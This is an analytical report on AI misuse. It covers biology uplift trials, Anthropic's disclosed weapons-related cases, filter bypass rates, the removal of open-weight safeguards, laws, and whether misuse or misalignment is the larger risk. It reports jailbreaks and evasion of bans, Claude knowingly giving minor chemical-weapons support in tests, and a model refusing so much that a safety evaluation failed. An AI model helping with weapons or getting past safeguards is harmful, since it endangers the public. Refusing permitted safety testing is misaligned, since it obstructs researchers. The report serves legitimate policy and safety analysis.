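The AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so some novices must have ignored good answers or asked poor questions. People could therefore get more out of the same models as they learn to use them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, so safeguards made little difference.

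### Trials in the laboratory

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran their trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, with employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task was a common procedure with harmless material. The AI group did better, but if AI had no effect, random assignment alone would give that group a lead at least this large about one time in four. An expert also helped participants who got stuck. The team described the trial as a pilot and used it mainly to learn how to design a larger one.

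Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They gave novices safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the tasks. The tasks used safe materials to model some of the steps in producing a virus. Half of the novices could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

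Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. But the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

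Almost everyone had expected a clearer result. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. On average, respondents predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much difference AI would make.

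The low completion rates also made the trial less informative. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or think of the right follow-up questions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hands-on technique better. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

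In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a different explanation, based on the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports that the models often gave wrong advice and that models from 2026 are more accurate. More accurate advice would change little if the novices failed only because they lacked manual skill, but if wrong advice contributed, the same trial might have a less reassuring result today.

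### Why companies added protections in 2025

Several developers had to decide how to protect their models before the large trial had results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models. The company said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but could no longer rule this out. In one of its planning exercises, people using Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues point out that such company trials had only about 8 to 10 participants.

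OpenAI took a similar step in July for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model might have reached an early warning level for this kind of risk, and it added protections too.

These companies add safeguards unless the evidence shows that a model is safe, so a small, inconclusive trial leads to more protection. This rule makes sense when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. An unnecessary filter inconveniences biologists, while a missing one could in the worst case contribute to a pandemic. Hong and colleagues' result suggests that the models of that time gave novices little practical help, but the developers could not have known this when they made their decisions.

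The concern has since moved from novices to trained scientists. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance. The company had tested this in 2026 with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Their plans averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference, though even the best plans were not fully workable. This was a written exercise, so it has the same limits as the ones from 2024.

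### The biological research that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's threat report also describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence before. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators found that the request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform also began sending other companies' models requests that Claude would refuse.

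In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a virus that already worries public health experts. The filters had restricted this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical. In the third, someone used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The last two researchers worked on toxins, largely for medical purposes, but one told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague.

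Anthropic eventually banned accounts in these cases, but its filters had not blocked the work in the last three. It says this was deliberate in the two toxin cases, because the same research could lead to new medicines. Some coverage missed the distinction between banning accounts and blocking the work. The subtitle of *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) includes the claim that the company "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats".

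The cases are weak evidence that AI helps people make weapons. The users were working scientists, apparently with laboratories and funding, and Claude mainly saved them time on reading, analysis and writing. Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

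Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, said it was impossible to tell from the report whether any of the research was connected to a weapons programme. Armies also study infections to protect their own troops. He thought the scientists might have used false accounts to hide their work, or simply to get the best tools available. To judge this, he would look at a researcher's publications, the institution's funding and other evidence of a weapons programme in the country. An AI company usually has little of this information.

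Others were more worried about the lack of rules. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases, but pointed out that no American policy requires developers to test their models for such risks. The progressive news site Common Dreams quoted Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who complained that the country was relying on AI companies to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction.

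### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons raise many of the same questions, but a chemical does not multiply or spread from person to person, so the harm depends much more on the quantity. The 2022 drug-discovery paper tested whether AI could propose toxic molecules, and later tests have examined whether models will help. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, in some tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons. This shows a flaw in the safeguards, but not how much the support would have added to what a person could find elsewhere, and no published trial of chemical work is comparable to the one in biology.

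### Conventional weapons

The evidence is more concrete for conventional weapons, because some of the users were already building them. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes six cases.

| Users | What they used Claude for | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One field test, which apparently failed |
| Freelancers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations and tests on real circuit boards |
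| A defence researcher in China | Software for planning attacks on radar and air defences | Twelve versions, with simulated targets in Taiwan |
| A person linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | A specification and proposal for a defence against torpedoes | More than 200 pages, outcome unknown |
| A procurement manager in Moscow | Buying goods with military uses through other countries | Some orders, deliveries mostly unclear |
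| A defence writer in China | Briefings on foreign weapons | Reports for senior officials |

AI probably made the most difference in Yemen, where the group used Claude in place of human software engineers. Such engineers may be hard to recruit in northern Yemen, so Claude may have supplied skills the group otherwise lacked. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code and another checking it. When the test firing failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. But Anthropic blocked many of the requests and has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. The ban may not stop the project, because the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

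In the other cases, AI seems mainly to have saved time. Anthropic says the users in the four development cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. The Russian freelancers were a small team that also did civilian work, and Anthropic could not confirm their claims of government funding. The briefings on foreign weapons relied on public sources that a person could have read without AI, though more slowly.

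Police and court records also include cases of individuals who consulted a chatbot before an attack. On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a rented vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He killed himself, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, and the local sheriff called it the first such case he knew of in the United States. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him only information already available online, along with warnings against illegal activity. He also had extensive military training, so there is little reason to think he needed the chatbot to carry out the attack.

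The second case is less clear. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. According to a federal court filing, he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. The filing also alleges that another man supplied him with materials and spent about two weeks at his home, where the two experimented together. The chatbot may have helped, but the other man allegedly provided materials and hands-on help that a chatbot could not.

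Court records show that an attacker asked a chatbot for help, but not what he would have done without it. They are also one-sided, because they seldom include people who gave up after a chatbot refused to help or people whose plans failed because its advice was wrong.

### Is the uplift serious or small?

People who think biological uplift is serious can point to the knowledge tests, on which novices with AI already outscore some experts. They also doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. It argues that the simplest kind of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience for protection is risky.

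Automation could also make manual skill less important. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which laboratory robots carried out instructions written by an AI model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can give more people access to specialised biological design software and let experts test far more designs.

Even modest help from AI could matter because the possible harm is so large. In a hypothetical case, ten people try to start a pandemic, each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and a success would kill ten million people. The expected number of deaths is about 10,000. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, that number would rise to about 14,000, although the chance that any of them would succeed would still be only about 0.14%.

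Hong and colleagues' main result supports the view that AI gives attackers little extra help. Their novices had a laboratory, materials and eight weeks of paid time, yet hardly any finished, with or without AI. A real attacker would have to obtain all of this without attracting attention and combine the separate tasks into one project. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article from September 2026, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient.

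I think the stronger case is that the models of mid-2025 helped novices only a little. That case is weaker for current models, which give more accurate advice, and weaker still for people with some training, who can recognise a wrong answer and already have laboratory skills. Nobody seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial with such people.

Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current AI agents would do most to settle the dispute. The new trial would include trained biologists as well as novices, and participants would have to combine safe tasks into a single project. If people with AI finished several times as often as people without it, the case for serious uplift would be much stronger. If they still did no better despite accurate advice, hands-on skill would most likely be the limiting factor, and the case for small uplift would hold for newer models too.

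Such a trial would need to be large. If 6.6% of the comparison group again finished, the trial would need about 640 novices for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, or about 200 for a tripling. Its results would also become outdated quickly. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running trials every six months, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff rather than of money.

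## How far do safeguards, laws and defensive AI limit misuse?

Safeguards have made the leading closed models harder to misuse, but determined users can still defeat them. They do much less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove them. The best open-weight models are only about three to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Most laws regulating AI developers are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. In software security, AI helps both attackers and defenders, and who gains more depends largely on how quickly people install security updates.

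### Safeguards in and around the model

Developers can start by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective as protections added after training at preventing people from retraining a model for harm. Filtering seems to work better for removing a broad field of knowledge than for preventing one narrow behaviour. But sorting huge datasets is expensive and error-prone, especially across many languages. A model that knows little virology is also less useful to vaccine researchers.

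Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and include known attacks in the training so that they learn to resist those attacks. Attacks succeed less often than they used to, but people keep finding new ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowdsourcing project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Filters are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers used 10,000 machine-written attacks to test filters meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by about 24%. In a public challenge soon afterwards, 4 of 339 participants got past the filters at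 all eight levels.

Because a determined user can keep trying, filters work best when the company also monitors accounts. Suppose each attempt independently has a 4.4% chance of success. Someone who can make 50 attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 20% chance if the company closes the account after five. Real users learn from their failures, so these figures probably understate their chances. They can also open new accounts, as the operator of the biology platform did within days of Anthropic's ban. Identity checks make this slower and more expensive.

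A company can also limit who gets its strongest model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, offering it for defensive work through Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting software flaws. Limiting access gives defenders a head start until another developer releases a similar model more widely.

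### Protections outside AI

Some protections work whether or not the attacker used AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software often missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. Screening has been mostly voluntary, so an attacker could order from a supplier that does not screen.

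Banks can stop a fraud even after the victim has been deceived. UK Finance estimates that British banks prevented about 67 pence of every pound that criminals tried to take through unauthorised payments in 2024. That figure excludes payments that customers are tricked into making themselves, which are the main target of AI impersonation. To stop these, a bank has to question an instruction that really came from its customer.

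### The cost of blocking too much

Even an accurate filter blocks many harmless requests if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 95.6% of those and 0.38% of the rest. It would block about 96 dangerous requests and 3,800 harmless ones, or roughly 40 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

These mistakes mainly affect people whose work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security researchers. Bengio and colleagues note that enforcement against suspicious users can also hinder research on AI safety. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, could not complete its test of Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability because the model refused so many requests.

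Companies can block less legitimate research by relaxing their filters for researchers they have checked. Passing these checks is easier for a large laboratory with a compliance office than for a student or an independent researcher. Overly strict filters can also weaken security if they stop defenders from using AI to examine a flaw that attackers can examine with a less restricted model.

### Why open-weight models change the problem

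Once a model's weights are public, its developer loses control over how it is used. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with the weights can often easily undo the model's training to refuse. Filtering dangerous information out of the training data is more durable because the model never learns it, though someone could try to teach it later.

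GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, The Next Web reports. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues defeated them in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. Closed models can be bypassed too, and The Next Web cites researchers who found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of models from xAI and Google. However, a company can repair a closed model for all its users at once, which it can't do with an open-weight model.

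How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability and counts the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, uses a version of Epoch AI's own index that covers hacking skills. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares GLM-5.2 with older closed models.

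| Ability | Open-weight model | Gap behind closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the American leader | 177 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | The best models from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
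| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The gap grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. Barry's figure is slightly larger, but the two used different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use, so the gap behind the most capable models is probably larger.

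The gap between open and closed models may be small in biology as well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 test of practical biological knowledge in which OpenAI's open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. In AISI's test, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model did not get as far.

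### The case for openness

Supporters of open-weight models point out that most users have legitimate purposes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose crop diseases on a phone without a signal. Hospitals and companies can run the models without sending private data to anyone else. Safety researchers, including AISI's, also need the weights for some of their work.

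Another argument is that openness helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. He thinks developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

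Supporters of open models can also argue that one more release adds little risk when similar models are already available. This may be true of each release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases can add up to a large one. In July, Lawfare, a site on law and national security, published an article arguing that governments cannot keep dangerous models from bad actors and should focus on securing computer systems instead. Washington debated a ban on open models that summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

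Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to find and repair some flaws, but many organisations take longer to install an update.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Most developers' frontier safety frameworks use if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add protections before releasing it.

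The triggers differ between companies. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI must add safeguards and security controls if a model reaches the "high" level, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model reaches the "critical" level, meaning it could open up entirely new routes to such harm, OpenAI must halt development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Meta's framework rules out releasing a high-risk model, while xAI bases its thresholds on scores in public tests.

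Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could improve substantially by adopting practices their competitors already use.

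The commitments were often too vague for outsiders to check. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause in development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Several measured their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry. Some had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

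Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a company's actual precautions may be better or worse than its score. Their standard is also demanding for an industry that has had only a few years to develop its rules. But outsiders have little other evidence, since Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. The frameworks also contain little about common harms such as fake intimate images, and some developers have no framework. Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

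### Which laws are in force?

Some laws regulate the companies that develop AI, while others punish people who use it to cause particular harms.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, EU enforcement since August 2026 | Documentation for all models, and measures against serious risks for the most advanced |
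| EU AI Act, ban on "nudification" systems | In effect from December 2026 | AI that makes child abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Registration, published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| US Take It Down Act | Offences since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes |
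| UK offences on fake intimate images of adults | Sharing since January 2024, creating since February 2026 | Sharing, creating or requesting images without consent |

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks to computer security and risks of harmful manipulation (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Act itself says relatively little about the malicious use of AI agents, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, and the detailed precautions are in its voluntary code of practice.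 The Commission lists nine prohibitions, including a newer ban on AI that makes abusive sexual images.

California's law lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This could encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since a framework with fewer commitments is harder to break. New York will fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which starts in 2027.

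These state laws focus on rare disasters. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Ordinary fraud falls far below that threshold. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must register and publish a framework, so a smaller company with an equally capable model is exempt. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but New York's public records law does not cover the reports, so outside researchers may learn little from them.

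The laws on sexual images deal with much more common harms. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. British law has banned realistic fake images of child abuse since 1994, and the ban covers those made with AI. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to criminalise AI tools designed to make such images. These laws give victims a remedy and make it riskier to openly run an app that makes illegal images or share its output. They are harder to enforce against someone who uses an open-weight model at home and shares the results anonymously.

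### Do attackers or defenders gain more from AI?

In software security, defenders have some lasting advantages. A company can examine its own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect millions of users. If AI makes it easy to search for flaws, defenders could find most of the serious ones before release. They may also get the strongest models first, as they did with Project Glasswing.

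Attackers need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to find and repair nearly all of them. A repair protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose users receive a repair 14 days after it is published. If attackers need 30 days to build an attack from it, users who install the repair promptly are safe from that attack. If AI cuts that time to 2 days, the same users are exposed for 12 days.

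In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Google's case of November 2026, in which an automated system attacked websites through recently fixed flaws, suggests that criminals are already exploiting the delay before fixes are installed.

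AI has also found many flaws for defenders. Besides the 10,000 from Project Glasswing, SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. But these totals do not show how many of the flaws have been repaired. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In practice, people also have to check that a repair does not break anything else, and then get users to install it.

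Defenders who control their software and can update it automatically will probably gain more from AI than attackers do in the long run. For now, attackers probably have the advantage against organisations that update slowly, such as hospitals with old equipment and small firms without security staff. AISI estimates that open models are roughly four to seven months behind closed ones, so these organisations would have about that long to prepare after a closed model gains a new hacking ability.

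Fraud is different because no update can make people harder to deceive. A warning helps those who remember it, but fraudsters can change the story or look for someone who missed the warning. AI therefore probably helps fraudsters more than defenders while they are winning a victim's trust. Banks have a better chance of stopping the fraud when the victim tries to send money, since they can use AI to compare the payment with millions of others and delay it if it looks suspicious.

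A biological attack is harder to carry out than a cyberattack, but one that succeeded would be much harder to stop. Once a disease is spreading, defenders need tests, drugs and vaccines, which take far longer to deliver than a software update. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. AI may shorten the design work, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time, so preventing an attack matters more in biology than in software.

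## Does misuse get too much attention, or the wrong kind?

Measures against misuse take money, talent and political time that could go to other AI risks, and critics with differing views think the balance is wrong. Judging by the evidence, misuse as a whole probably doesn't get too much attention. The stronger criticism is that people focus too much on the wrongdoer and the model, and too little on the competition and concentrated power that can make both more dangerous.

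### Harms that nobody intends

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents hides harms that nobody intends. Both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers then look for remedies at that step, such as punishing the culprit or writing guidelines for engineers. But often the danger would be much the same if that person had behaved differently, because other people face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

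Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies either quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped start and widen the war, although most governments thought they were defending themselves. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

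AI could change incentives in a similar way. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a government might fear losing its weapons and escalate first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI. In computer security, AI that helped attackers more than defenders would give states more reason to break into each other's networks in advance. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy, none of which requires a wrongdoer.

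Incentives can also cause harms that look like accidents or misuse. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. A better vision system would not have removed that pressure. Competition could weaken safeguards against misuse in the same way, and several AI companies already judge their models' risks relative to those of rival models.

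The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a good reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that companies in many industries, including meatpacking, steamboats and airlines, have competed by neglecting safety, and that regulation ended these races by making companies bear the cost. They also give a counterexample: Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo led the market.

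A few car companies are weak evidence that safety is profitable, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media companies did not follow the pattern, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to one product. They also leave out military AI, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument is strongest, because no world government can make rival armies answer for the risks they impose on each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose international agreements, which have sometimes worked, as with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

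### Loss of control and the problem of obedience

Some people who worry most about misalignment think that a focus on misuse misses the larger danger. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, accepts that misuse could cause harm on a global scale. It compares AI to nuclear technology, where a bomb can destroy a city but a reactor can also melt down even if its operator means well. Similarly, an AI that pursued its own goals could threaten civilisation even if nobody misused it, so preventing misuse would not be enough.

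A stronger version of this view is that misuse is also the easier problem, and *Misalignment or misuse?*, by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, offers some support for it. Whether a person succeeds in misusing AI depends on many things that society can influence, such as who has access, what other resources they have and who is watching them. Society could do little about an AI that was already powerful enough to take over and wanted to. But the paper does not conclude that misuse is easy to prevent, and it points out that no leading company has managed to do so.

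There is little evidence that misuse draws research away from loss of control. In Silva's count of conference papers, far more dealt with how models function and how to train them than with most kinds of misuse. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, says that many potentially catastrophic forms of misuse have been studied less than misaligned AI. He draws on a 2019 survey in which researchers' median estimates put about 40% of the probability of AI catastrophe on scenarios other than takeover, including wars and misuse. Their median confidence in these estimates was only 2 out of 7. Martin also uses "misuse" for almost any catastrophe that results from human decisions, including some that Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call structural.

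Work on one of the two problems can also make the other worse. Someone who wants to use AI to seize power needs a system that reliably carries out a long plan, and a system with unpredictable goals would be of little use. Alignment methods make AI more predictable and useful, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many of them plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Companies also train their models to be harmless, but a model never trained to be helpful would have been much less dangerous to begin with. The same methods can also instil other goals. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic researchers acknowledged that their technique for training a model on written principles would also make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

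The trade-off holds when a method makes AI do what its controller wants and a malicious person can become the controller. Anyone with an account can try deceptive requests, but retraining a model or editing its internal activity requires deeper access. Publishing the model's weights gives everyone that access. Even if the weights stay secret, the developer's staff still have access and could misuse it themselves or come under pressure from a government.

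| Measure | Likely effect on the risk of losing control | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI follow its controller's wishes more precisely | Lower | Higher |
| Making AI easy to correct and redirect | Lower | Higher |
| Making AI's behaviour stable under hostile requests | Little direct effect | Lower |
| Publishing the weights of a powerful model | Unclear, since it helps safety researchers but makes safe use harder to ensure | Unclear, since it arms more people but spreads power |
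| Slowing a race between developers | Lower | Lower |
| Requiring outside risk assessments before release | Lower | Lower |

Designing an AI to resist misuse may not avoid the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a superhuman AI agent with this goal would usually succeed, but customers may not want an assistant that resists their instructions. Many safety researchers also want AI that people can correct, and a system that resists a thief's attempt to redirect it may resist its developer's attempt to fix a mistake.

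The social measures in the last two rows of the table are more promising. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that such measures, along with legal liability and identity checks on customers, seldom reduce one risk by increasing the other, which is a reason to put more weight on them. Their argument is speculative because it concerns AI that does not yet exist and covers only a few alignment methods. It still shows that funding alignment research will not necessarily reduce misuse, and could increase it.

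### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor object instead that companies and governments try to stop misuse in the wrong place. They view AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects will be large but gradual. On this view, the main defences belong at the point where an attacker tries to do harm.

Their main reason is that a model usually lacks the context to recognise misuse. Phishers and marketing staff both read public profiles and write persuasive emails, and the harmful purpose lies only in how the attacker combines these steps. Refusing every such request would make a model useless to honest customers, while accepting them all would help criminals. Giving the model more information about its users, such as their search history, would improve its judgement but create new privacy and security risks. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in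 training models to refuse, because it hinders casual wrongdoers.

Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people from phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is screening orders for dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such measures with "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think this would require ever harsher enforcement as training became cheaper. It would also leave society relying on a few models, so that one flaw could affect everyone, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

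The argument about context is weaker for some harms than for others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* mentions the counterargument that some outputs are harmful in themselves, so the model is the most efficient place to stop them. Child sexual abuse images are the clearest case because they are illegal whatever the user's purpose, and a model can refuse to make them without knowing the context.

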